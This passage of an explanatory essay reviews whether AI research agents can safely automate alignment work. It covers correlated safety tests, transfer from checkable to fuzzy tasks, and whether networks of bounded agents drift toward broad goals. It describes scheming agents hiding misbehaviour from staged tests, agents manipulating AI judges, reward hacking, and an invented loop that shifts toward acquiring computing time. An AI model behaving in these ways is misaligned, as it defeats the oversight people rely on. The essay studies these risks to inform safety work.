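| 10 | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 11 |
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 101 | 1 in 11 |

After about five tests, more of the same kind hardly help, because the answer then depends almost entirely on the probability of a shared flaw, which none of the tests measures. Someone who treated 20 passes as independent would be wrong by a factor of several hundred million. This matters more for agents than for people because agents can produce results so easily.

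Using different kinds of test helps. If the ten tests form two groups of five, and each group has its own separate 10% chance of a flaw, ten passes leave a chance of about 1 in 94. If the tests instead form five pairs, each with its own separate 10% chance of a flaw, the chance is about 1 in 3,100. Ten tests therefore provide far stronger evidence when they fail for different reasons, much as varied tests of jailbreaks made it harder for agents to succeed with a single trick.

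The calculation also suggests that people can model correlations once they know about them, which is a reply to Bowkis and colleagues. They themselves mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that link each result to the assumptions it depends on and attach probabilities to the links. The shared flaw is a very small example of such a network. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) recommends that certificates of AI compliance report how the component measures, or the stages of an agent's work, are correlated. Barnes and Christiano also added a rule for answers that depend on one another. If an honest debater knows that claims A and B cannot both be true but not which is false, the debater can give A a probability of 50% and say that B's probability is zero if A is true.

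People can also look for the flaw directly by giving the ten tests to a model they have deliberately made unsafe. The model should pass about three tests if the tests are sound and about nine if they are flawed, so the result would usually show which is the case. But this works only if the flaw affects this model as it would affect one that became unsafe by itself, which is again a hard judgement about relevance.

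None of these methods covers a dependence that nobody has thought of, and comparing results in pairs won't always reveal one. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, there are three facts to record: how the first lands, how the second lands, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but knowing two determines the third. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every result that assumed it could not becomes unreliable at once.

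Combining evidence is difficult even in much smaller cases. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) based on models' inability to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the company had not analysed how much confidence its claims needed, and had not resolved some important doubts it had identified itself. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that a formal analysis of the evidence found only weak support for the stronger claims, such as the claim that the AI lacks the stealth of a top human expert.

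### Can trial and error correct the mistakes?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much alignment research is empirical and looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He expects conceptual research to be harder to evaluate, because people can do little to check an argument except think about it. But he also thinks automated empirical researchers could help a great deal to automate the rest of alignment research.

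Bowkis and colleagues agree that science often corrects itself, as physics did over the luminiferous aether. Correction is slower in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They think it is weaker still in alignment, because the most direct test of a safety assessment is to deploy the system, and a wrong assessment may lead to harm before anyone can correct it. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin describes the underlying trade-off, which is that researchers can often have direct feedback or safe feedback, but not both.

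This seems right about the final judgement but too pessimistic about much of the work leading up to it. For example, an earlier version of the prover-estimator debate paper had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error without deploying anything. The weak-to-strong method that looked excellent on small models failed as soon as researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. Safe tests that need few resources can expose many such mistakes, and research agents could run far more of them than people can.

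A company can also deploy a new agent in stages, giving it limited access at first and extending that access if it behaves well. This corrects mistakes if misaligned agents tend to misbehave in small matters before large ones. Current models mostly do, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that these models' misbehaviour is often easy to catch. Staged deployment fails if an agent behaves well because it has little to gain yet from misbehaving. METR warns that ordinary tests cannot tell real improvement from concealment, and that problem applies at every stage. So although Bowkis and colleagues assume that the research agents are not scheming, their case against trial and error is strongest when the next agent could be scheming.

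When each generation of agents helps assess the next, being able to correct mistakes between generations matters a lot. If every assessment has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, the chance of at least one over ten generations is about 40%. If people find and fix four out of five such errors before deployment, the chance that at least one remains falls to about 10%. Both figures treat the generations as independent. An agent that inherits its predecessor's blind spots could repeat the same error. This would lower the chance of at least one error, but nobody would be well placed to notice an error that did occur.

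### Choosing the tasks

All these methods check only the pieces somebody has chosen. If nobody lists the disruption from building a transit system, even a perfect estimate of its running costs won't reveal the omission. Christiano and colleagues make the designer responsible for choosing practice questions broad enough to cover every subquestion that might come up. They also point out that combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how to weigh present costs against distant ones.

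Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Someone has to decide whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. An assignment to find out whether a model is honest, and fix it if it isn't, could be split into separate tasks on lying under pressure, admitting unfinished work and citing sources accurately. Each task could have a good score, but none of the scores would show that the three together amount to honesty. Agents that raise the three scores may also make something else worse, as happened in August when all ten winning models became worse at following instructions.

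*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests having one agent propose the list and another point out what is missing. This should catch omissions that are obvious once somebody mentions them. It will catch fewer if both agents run on the same model and share the same blind spots. The paper also suggests judging a list by its real-world results, but for safety those results may come too late.

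The list of tasks also has to change as the research proceeds. The agent that worked on drifting data gave up its early approaches within a day, so a detailed plan made at the start would have been out of date by the next morning. If agents revise the list because people can't keep up, the combined system may behave more like a single agent. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents eventually to invent their own measures of alignment. A flaw in one of those measures would affect all later work that tries to score better on it.

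Researchers can at least measure how well agents make such choices. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records of a finished project too recent to be in its training data, then comparing the agent's next steps with those of the original researchers. They also suggest asking agents to forecast sets of related events, to test whether the agents combine dependent evidence correctly. Another proposal would reduce the amount of evidence to combine. An agent would replace a large body of papers with a few new studies, and developers would score it on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People could then check the new studies closely. But a high score would show only that the new studies captured what the original papers concluded, including any mistakes those papers shared.

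## Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

However finely people divide a research aim, some parts still require judgement, such as deciding how much an experiment proves or which direction to pursue next. Developers have little reliable data for training agents to make these decisions. Some hope they won't need much, because an agent that becomes very good at work people can check may also be good at work they can't.

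### From crisp tasks to fuzzy ones

Leike described an early version of this plan in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). People would train a roughly human-level AI to do alignment research, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that he was optimistic partly because he thought many tasks, including alignment research, are easier to evaluate than to do.

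By January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, his target was a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He expects people to understand such a model's work because it would be in their own field. But he reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite spending much of 2025 on them. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have correct labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques have nothing to improve.

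Leike suggests that developers could manage without a full solution by training a model on examples of good research taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth trying. They could also let agents try many ideas and replicate the interesting results. He adds that researchers spend only a small part of their time on decisions based on taste. But these decisions may matter more than the time spent on them suggests, because the agents in the shadow evaluations did sound engineering and failed mainly on decisions of this kind.

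Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's account of the April study, proposes a more specific route from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones:

1. Agents look for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher, on problems with known answers.
2. Researchers confirm that the methods also work in other domains.
3. Developers use the methods to train the agents on a fuzzy skill, such as scoping a research project, for which they have only imperfect judgements.
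4. The agents can then evaluate progress on research that has no score.

The agents have not completed step 2, because the methods tested so far did not carry over reliably to computer code or to Claude Sonnet 4. Step 3 would also be hard to evaluate, because developers could apply the method but could not calculate how well it had worked. The score in the April study compares the student with a model trained on correct labels, and nobody has a full set of those labels for scoping research projects.

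### Three ways to evaluate research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a clear measure has improved | Making a model less sycophantic; improving weak-to-strong training |
| Normal science | They run experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics | Finding that training on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned |
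| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | The original proposal for AI debate; the 2019 analysis of learned optimisation |

Whether research counts as checkable depends on how well its results can be evaluated, not on how much original thought it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Research can also become easier to evaluate over time. In 2018 people could do little with the idea of AI debate except argue about it, but researchers now train models to debate and measure the results.

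Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating normal science. Biologists and physicists have no single score to improve, yet they have made clear progress and often agree on it, because new experiments keep ruling out wrong interpretations. Researchers who experiment on AI models have some advantages over biologists and physicists, because they can look inside a model, change it and quickly see the effect. In philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, disagreements last much longer, although philosophers often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion.

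His optimism is mostly about people's ability to evaluate such work, and the shadow evaluations give it some support. Both questions were normal science, and the experts could see what was wrong with the papers. But the experts had already answered the same questions themselves, and reviewers of new research will not have done so.

Carlsmith expects automated empirical research to help with conceptual work by improving the methods for evaluating it. People can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by considering who wrote it and how carefully others reviewed it. Similarly, they can judge an AI's argument directly, perhaps with help from debate or decomposition, or study how the AI behaves and decide how far to trust it. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1, test it on level 2, and use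 the result as evidence about how it will do on level 3. Automated researchers could run many experiments like this, and could study models' internal activity for signs of what they are trying to do.

Carlsmith acknowledges that this evidence is worth little if the AI deliberately misleads people about how it will behave. Even with an honest AI, the evidence is useful only if the step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step from level 1 to level 2. That resemblance is plausible for harder problems in the same subject, but less so when the agent goes from running experiments to deciding whether they show that a more advanced model is safe.

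Carlsmith raises two other difficulties. First, skill may carry over well enough only in much more powerful and general systems, which are also more likely to scheme. Second, the case for trusting the first automated researcher is partly conceptual, because people have to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that they can do this without major conceptual advances.

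### Predicting an honesty test

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the "true task", what people want an agent to do, from a "training proxy", a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is being honest, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. Developers can score the predictions automatically, and an agent that predicts well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do.

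But an agent can predict an evaluation's results perfectly without understanding its flaws. Suppose an evaluation tests 100 models for honesty, and 20 of them are dishonest. Ten of the dishonest models lie outright and fail, while the other ten give vague answers and pass. Two agents learn to predict all 100 results, but only one has worked out that dishonest models can pass by giving vague answers. The other assumes that every model that passes is honest.

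| | Agent that sees the flaw | Agent that trusts the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results predicted correctly | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Models correctly judged honest or dishonest | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

More training on the proxy can't improve the second agent, because it already gets a perfect score on it. Developers can't tell which kind of agent they have without knowing that the ten vague models are dishonest, and finding that out is the true task.

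Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to validate a training proxy. Researchers could develop a theory of how training generalises that can predict what an agent will do on the true task, or they could get better at evaluating the true task, for instance through debate. With better evaluation, they could train agents on the true task directly, though it might take fewer resources to train on the proxy and use the evaluation only as a check.

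Models already do many fuzzy tasks well, including writing, and this is the usual argument that skill carries over from checkable tasks. But writing is poor evidence for this because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, people judge writing reliably, so developers can train models on human feedback about it. Chen and colleagues cite the danger of hard-to-supervise tasks as a reason for studying alignment failures that already had benchmarks, although people still had to choose the benchmarks.

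Research taste can also be trained through a proxy. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small language models to predict which of two research ideas scored higher on a benchmark, using 11,488 pairs of ideas drawn from 724 leaderboards. This is useful for choosing between two ways to improve a benchmark score, but the answers don't show whether the score was worth improving.

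The argument about proxies shows that a high score is not enough to establish transfer. Transfer could still be common, because training might usually produce the agent that sees the flaw. Researchers can study how often transfer happens by using fuzzy tasks that people judge reasonably well.

### Maths and conversation

Practice on checkable tasks improves performance on other checkable tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks with hidden tests raised its scores by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six outside coding benchmarks. On one of these, made up of builds that take several hours, the model went from completing one task in 20 to five in 20.

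Results are more mixed when models are tested outside the subject they were trained on. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics alone made only limited gains in other subjects. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the extent of transfer beyond the training domain "remains actively debated".

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer in both directions between mathematics and open-ended conversation. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. A verifier compared the model's final answer with a known correct one. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer. The table's last two columns give scores on open-ended requests, where another AI model compared the responses with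 those of a reference model.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
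| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Skill carried over in both directions, but more from conversation to mathematics than the reverse. On MATH500, training on conversation produced 93% of the gain from training on mathematics with a verifier. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, training on mathematics produced 45% and 71% of the gain from training on conversation. Training with the verifier was still slightly better on the hardest competition problems.

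More varied checkable questions helped conversation only a little. An existing model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored just 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. This is evidence that, at least at this scale, varied checkable tasks alone are not enough to produce skill at uncheckable ones. Adding feedback on uncheckable tasks worked better, and reduced mathematics performance little or not at all.

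The experiment used small models giving single replies, so the results may not hold for large research agents. The AI judge and the reward model may also score the same traits highly, which would exaggerate the gains from the reward model. Conversation is a fuzzy task on which human preferences are a fairly good guide, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when those preferences are systematically wrong.

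### Judging arguments

Conceptual alignment research has more in common with philosophy than with chat. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines three tests of this sort of reasoning. In the first, models rate arguments, and researchers compare the ratings with an expert's. The second checks whether the probabilities models give are consistent (A and B together can't be more likely than A alone), and the third consists of multiple-choice questions about decision theory. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and Cooper and colleagues put the highest achievable score at about 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

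*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) likewise reports that a company's newer and larger models generally judge philosophical arguments better. Some of this improvement may carry over from training on checkable tasks. But newer models also differ in their training text and in how much human feedback they received, so the trend doesn't establish the cause.

Two details suggest that skill carries over only partly. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but not on this index. Models have also nearly solved the decision theory questions, which have correct answers (Fable 5 got 98% right), while ratings of arguments remain well below their ceiling. METR (2026) found a similar difference among agents working inside AI companies. The agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress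 was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker on problems that required strategic judgement.

Agents often solve checkable problems by trying a solution, finding its faults and fixing them. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) applied this process to definitions of 20 concepts. In repeated rounds, one copy of a model looked for counterexamples to a definition and another repaired the definition. The definitions grew longer without becoming more accurate. A model acting as judge also accepted about twice as many counterexamples as human experts did, so the process lacked the reliable check that tests give a coding agent.

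A small amount of expert feedback can improve such a judge considerably. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on a few hundred expert ratings of critiques, which closed about half of the gap between it and Claude Opus 4.8. In one test, the untrained model gave very high marks to 29% of the worthless AI-written critiques, while the trained model gave such marks to none. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not simply learned to recognise a style.

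This supports Leike's suggestion of training on targeted examples. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques in the dataset, so the judge may have learned some of Cooper's quirks. The researchers also expect reward hacking to be a major problem if anyone trains other models to score well with this judge, because it probably has many weaknesses to exploit.

### Tests with hidden answers

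Bowkis and colleagues would use finished projects that agents have not seen to test training proxies, as well as to measure the agents' choices. Developers could train copies of an agent on different proxies, then see which copy makes the best decisions on these projects. Older models would be useful because more research has appeared since their training ended. The results would show which proxies transfer to real research decisions, without anyone having to judge an unsolved problem.

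*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of research taste but does not compare proxies. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on a collection of papers that ended in 2025. The researchers compared these proposals with what people in the same four fields published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the papers that people cited, and 18% at matching their ideas. They chose the same tasks and general methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

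A low score on this test doesn't always mean the idea is bad, since a proposal better than anything published would also fail to match the published work. A proposal can also score highly by repeating a mistake that a whole field shares. For example, a model given the physics of 1880 might well have scored highly by proposing more work on the luminiferous aether.

Researchers can also use questions that experts can answer but other people can't. They give non-experts an AI assistant and a method such as debate, and see how much closer they come to the experts' answers. Carlsmith imagines physicists who don't know string theory using an AI to reproduce recent results that its developers had kept out of its training data. For conceptual work, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who had missed them could find them with help. Carlsmith also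 suggests building small simulated societies, asking an AI to forecast what happens in them, and then running the simulation to check the forecast.

Tests that take their answers from experts can't reveal errors the experts share. A test built from finished research can reveal these errors if a later experiment settled the question. The most informative tests would use projects whose results surprised the field, because an agent that had only learned to agree with experts would get them wrong.

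## Can a set of narrow systems end up pursuing a broad goal?

Agents do not yet have reliable judgement about research, so people who use them for a broad aim mostly manage that aim themselves and give the agents bounded jobs. Someone or something still has to decide which job comes next, which results to keep and when to stop. The system that connects the agents can take over those decisions from people, even if no agent ever receives a broad goal.

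### Where the aim sits

One can find what sets a system's broad goal by imagining a change to one part at a time and asking whether the overall work would change direction. In the August study of alignment failures, people set the goal. Chen and colleagues chose the failures, the tests and the time limits. A different model might have found different methods, but it would have worked on the same failures.

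The broad goal can also belong to an agent that delegates work. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent gave small jobs to subagents but kept responsibility for the research question and decided when to abandon a hypothesis. Changing its instructions could have changed the whole paper, whereas changing a subagent's would have changed one result.

Shared memory is a less obvious place for a broad goal to arise. Agents that start each job with no memory of earlier ones often read a common file of findings, failed attempts and next steps. If one agent writes in it that the project needs more computing time, that line can influence hundreds of later jobs.

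A rule that selects whichever results score best may also push a system in one direction, even though no part of the system represents that direction. Drexler accepted this when he revisited his services model in 2023. He still thought that services with limited time and resources would have no use for the usual instrumental subgoals, but he expected those subgoals to emerge as evolutionary tendencies of the whole system.

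### A loop of bounded steps

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a company wants more honest models and runs these steps every day:

1. A planner reads a shared notebook of advice and has one hour to write 20 proposals.
2. Other agents carry out the proposals in 12 hours, within the day's computing budget.
3. An evaluator scores the resulting models on a set of honesty tests.
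4. An editor keeps the advice that preceded the largest gains over the past week, drops the rest and fills the gaps with variations on what it kept.
5. A scheduler starts the next round.

Each step has a subject, a deadline and a clear end point, but the loop as a whole has no end point, because nobody has decided how much honesty is enough and step 5 always leads back to step 1.

Now suppose that 1% of the advice in the notebook is to secure more computing time first. Extra machines help with the following days' experiments, so in each round this advice is 1.2 times as likely to survive as any other. The odds that a given piece of advice is of this kind are then

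odds after n rounds = (1 / 99) × 1.2ⁿ

Its share of the notebook is about 6% after 10 rounds, 49% after 25 and 99% after 50. In less than two months, the loop has shifted from honesty experiments to prioritizing computing time.

None of the agents has any use for more computers next week, and the planner that requests them will finish within the hour. A deadline removes an agent's reason to gather resources that arrive too late, but the notebook carries the benefit from one deadline to the next. Replacing the planner would change little. Erasing the notebook would only delay the outcome if advice to request more computers ever reappeared, because the editor would favour it again.

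The effect depends on the agents being able to get more computing time. If their accounts can't obtain any, the advice has no advantage. The company could also give the whole loop an end date and a total budget, and require a person to approve any change to either. It could instead judge advice only by the same day's results, but this would make the research worse. The editor would discard advice to build a cleaner dataset or a better test, because either may take a week to improve results.

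A reviewer who compares each job with its instructions might find nothing wrong, because each request for computing time looks reasonable. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this general problem as a gap between verifying the safety of each agent and assuring the safety of the system.

### Too weak to matter, or too strong to be safe?

In the example, the trouble comes from the connections between harmless agents, but Soares expects it to come from inside one of the agents. In 2022 he wrote an imaginary exchange with Drexler, warning readers that it might misrepresent Drexler's actual views. He argues that separate services working on parts of a hard problem will achieve too little to matter unless one of them has the kind of general intelligence the problem requires. The developers of that service would then face the whole alignment problem within it.

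The argument relies on what Soares calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start generalising rapidly to new domains, but the training that had kept it aligned won't generalise with them. Much of the new ability might not come from training, just as much of what people know comes from culture rather than their genes. He also expects developers who don't divide their systems into separate services to pull ahead of those who do, and to cause a catastrophe before the others can prevent it.

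In 2023, Drexler described an alternative he calls an "open agency". It divides a large task into roles but doesn't limit how capable the systems filling those roles can be. In his words, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The table compares an open agency with a single agent that does everything.

| | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Sit inside the agent, which may defend them | People supply them as prompts |
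| Plans | May be hidden or impossible to interpret | Several models write plans, and others compare and criticise them |
| Actions | The agent carries out its own plan | Separate agents take small steps with schedules and budgets |
| Control | People confront one powerful and possibly deceptive system | Independent monitors help people revise the plan |

To develop a drug, for example, some models would propose research plans, and people would discard most of them. Other models would look for faults in the remaining plans, and separate agents would run the experiments and report on them. Drexler sees no need for this division of work in narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving a car, where a single agent may be efficient and cause no problems.

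This is a good answer to the claim that services must be too weak. Research agents in 2026 are general models in limited roles, and they do useful work. Whether this also answers the worry about a dangerous service depends on the critics. If the planner has a harmful aim and the critic shares it, the critic may approve a harmful plan. Drexler proposes using critics that have different knowledge, compete to find faults and have no memory of earlier encounters, which makes lasting cooperation difficult. Developers don't always do this. In the August study, for example, the agents and their monitor ran on the same model.

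Drexler himself calls agents built on language models opaque and unitary, and doubts that they are the best starting point for safe AI. An easily changed prompt also doesn't ensure that the whole system's goal is easy to change. Companies and governments divide their work into roles too, and their goals can be very hard to change. In the honesty loop, giving the planner a new prompt would leave the editor's rule unchanged.

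A more ambitious version comes from the researcher davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft from December 2022 that he now considers largely outdated. It works roughly as follows:

1. AI services help people build a formal model of the world that people can understand.
2. Other services help them state, in the same formal language, what they want and what must not happen.
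3. An AI searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that does well in the model.
4. A verified program checks that the policy stays within the stated limits.
5. People review the policy. If they approve it, it runs at a high level and hands detailed tasks to agents that work for very short periods.

On this plan, the system that searches for policies may well be a general AI, so davidad accepts the possibility that Soares considers dangerous. He relies on the formal check to reject anything harmful the search produces. The hard part is then getting the specification right, as it was with the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but describing the world is much harder than stating a theorem. A commenter on the draft noted that an AI able to find such a policy would also tend to exploit any weakness in the specification.

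The plan also keeps a broad aim. davidad suggests that the top-level policy might run for decades, and only the agents below it have short tasks. People can read and dispute the aim because it is written in one place. He thinks that if one of his assumptions is false, people will find out before they deploy anything.

### The pressure to combine services

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) raises a similar dilemma but bases it on competition. More powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

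One of Ngo's reasons is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would form this impression while another wrote the essay. An AI could learn its own way to divide the work, but people might not understand the division. Calling the parts "services" would then offer little reassurance, since one could equally call each lobe of the human brain a service.

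He also expects services to merge. People use most of the same mental abilities for nearly everything they do. If many services need the same abilities, it is cheaper to build one system that has them all and can pick up new tasks quickly.

People may also drop out of the process. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and it may link the two systems and give them an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

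The most important objection for research concerns the overseer, the service that combines all the others to perform new tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor long plans. If it had a goal of its own, it could pursue that goal through the other services. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case they still disagree about how well such an overseer could compete.

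Developers have since merged abilities much as Ngo expected, but they have not had to merge the jobs. The April study found that prescribed workflows made its agents do worse, which partly supports his doubts about human-designed divisions. Overseers are not very good yet. The main agents in the shadow evaluations had most trouble with the decisions an overseer makes, such as when to start again and how to use the remaining budget. This weakness limits the damage overseers could do for now, but it also gives developers a commercial reason to make them better at these decisions.

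Ngo agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. He also considers a superintelligent collection of services much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than an unbounded agent. But he doubts this situation would last, because someone would eventually build such an agent and it would overtake the services.

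### General ability from limited agents

A collection of narrow systems could also become generally capable without anyone planning it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this the "patchwork AGI hypothesis".

A group of narrow agents can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone. In one example, an agent plans a financial report and delegates the search for news and company filings to a second agent. A third extracts figures from the filings, a fourth writes code to analyse trends, and the first combines the results. Such groups appeal to businesses, which have little reason to pay for the most powerful model when a cheap specialist will do.

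Tomašev and colleagues think a network could become general gradually, as its agents acquire more skills, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better way to assign tasks. It might not need a central coordinator, since agents could find one another and buy the skills they lack. If the agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work, the researchers would still call the network a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. This reverses the arrangement in which people set the goal and agents do the bounded tasks.

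Nobody could recognise such a network by testing one model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

The hypothesis is mainly about ability. A network that can do anything a person can do may still have no overall goal, just as a city has people with almost every skill but no single aim. Tomašev and colleagues mention that groups can have motivations distinct from those of their members, as some philosophers argue corporations do. But the financial report shows only how abilities combine. For the network to pursue a broad goal, something also has to carry decisions from one task to the next, as the notebook and the editor do in the honesty loop.

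One argument for expecting a patchwork has also weakened. Tomašev and colleagues wrote when most models could only handle software tasks of less than three hours, which was a reason to pool agents. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, and one general model can now search, read documents and run code by itself. Developers still use many agents at once, but these are often copies of one model working in parallel. Copies add speed more than new skills, and they tend to share faults.

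Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, built around a market in which agents trade services under rules that people set.

| Layer | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limits on outside access; charges for harm to others; automatic halts when activity surges | Each useful connection to the world is also a way for harm to get out |
| Safety of each agent | Tests of robustness; reliable ways to stop an agent and everything it has delegated | Containing an agent strictly may not be fully possible |
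| Monitoring | Trained human overseers; searches for clusters that act as a unit | Agents may produce more decisions than people can check |
| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, taxes on dangerous concentrations of computing power | Many contributors make it hard to say who is responsible |

The market would operate inside a "sandbox". *Virtual Agent Economies*, a related 2025 paper, distinguishes sandboxes by how easily they exchange things with the outside world. It notes that if the boundary is fully permeable and nobody designed it, the agents are in effect taking part in the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues favour a boundary that people can monitor, with a gate on every channel, over complete isolation, which would make the market unrealistic.

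Several of these measures would help with the honesty loop. An automatic halt could trigger when one group of agents starts to take an unusual share of the computing power. A fee for adding repetitive material to a shared database would make it more expensive to fill the notebook with one kind of advice. Before a risky job, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had behaved maliciously or negligently.

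But a payment rule is still a specification. When a task has no exact test, Tomašev and colleagues would let an AI judge decide whether the agent has earned its fee, and they acknowledge that agents might manipulate the judge. Flawed proxies would then cause the same trouble in the market as in a single scored task, but at a larger scale. Careful agents would also cost more to run and could lose customers to careless ones, unless safety certificates let them charge more.

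The layers, like ten safety tests, give strong protection only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe and regulate transactions more easily than reasoning inside a model. This is plausible when the agents exchange readable messages, but less reassuring if one capable model fills most of the roles. The researchers also say that people would first need to build and test different market designs on narrow uses.

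### Would developers keep systems narrow?

Developers consider more than safety when they decide how much to delegate, and the debate about these other considerations predates modern language models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people could build very capable AI as a tool, much like Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but doesn't drive the car. An advanced tool would calculate which action best served some purpose, explain that action, its likely results and the alternatives, and leave the decision to a person. Karnofsky thought such a tool could also help researchers work out how to build a safe agent if they ever wanted one.

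The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so companies will let the AI act on its own. Agents should also become more intelligent, because learning well involves choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to spend computing time, and an agent can make these choices itself while a tool leaves them to its user.

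The August study offers some evidence for the second reason, since the agents' advantage over human researchers seemed to come mostly from being able to test so many ideas.

Drexler's 2023 reassessment falls between these positions. He thought his abstract model of AI development fitted the world quite well, but he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He saw this as compatible with bounded work, because prompts and extra training adapt a general model to a particular role.

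Drexler also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, undercut his earlier argument that general agents would be more complex to build than services. The same model that performs a bounded task can play the role of an agent with much broader goals if someone prompts it to. He still saw no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than a set of services, but he thought such agents were likely to be developed. He expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, power-seeking or malicious people.

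### How laboratories direct agents in late 2026

Each forecast has turned out partly right. In AI research, agents that run experiments have largely replaced Karnofsky's kind of tool, which would only recommend them. But people still decide what to do with most of the results. Developers also use general models for bounded jobs, which fits Drexler's revised view better than his original one.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its staff still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. The agents' abilities are uneven. According to November figures in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026),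 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

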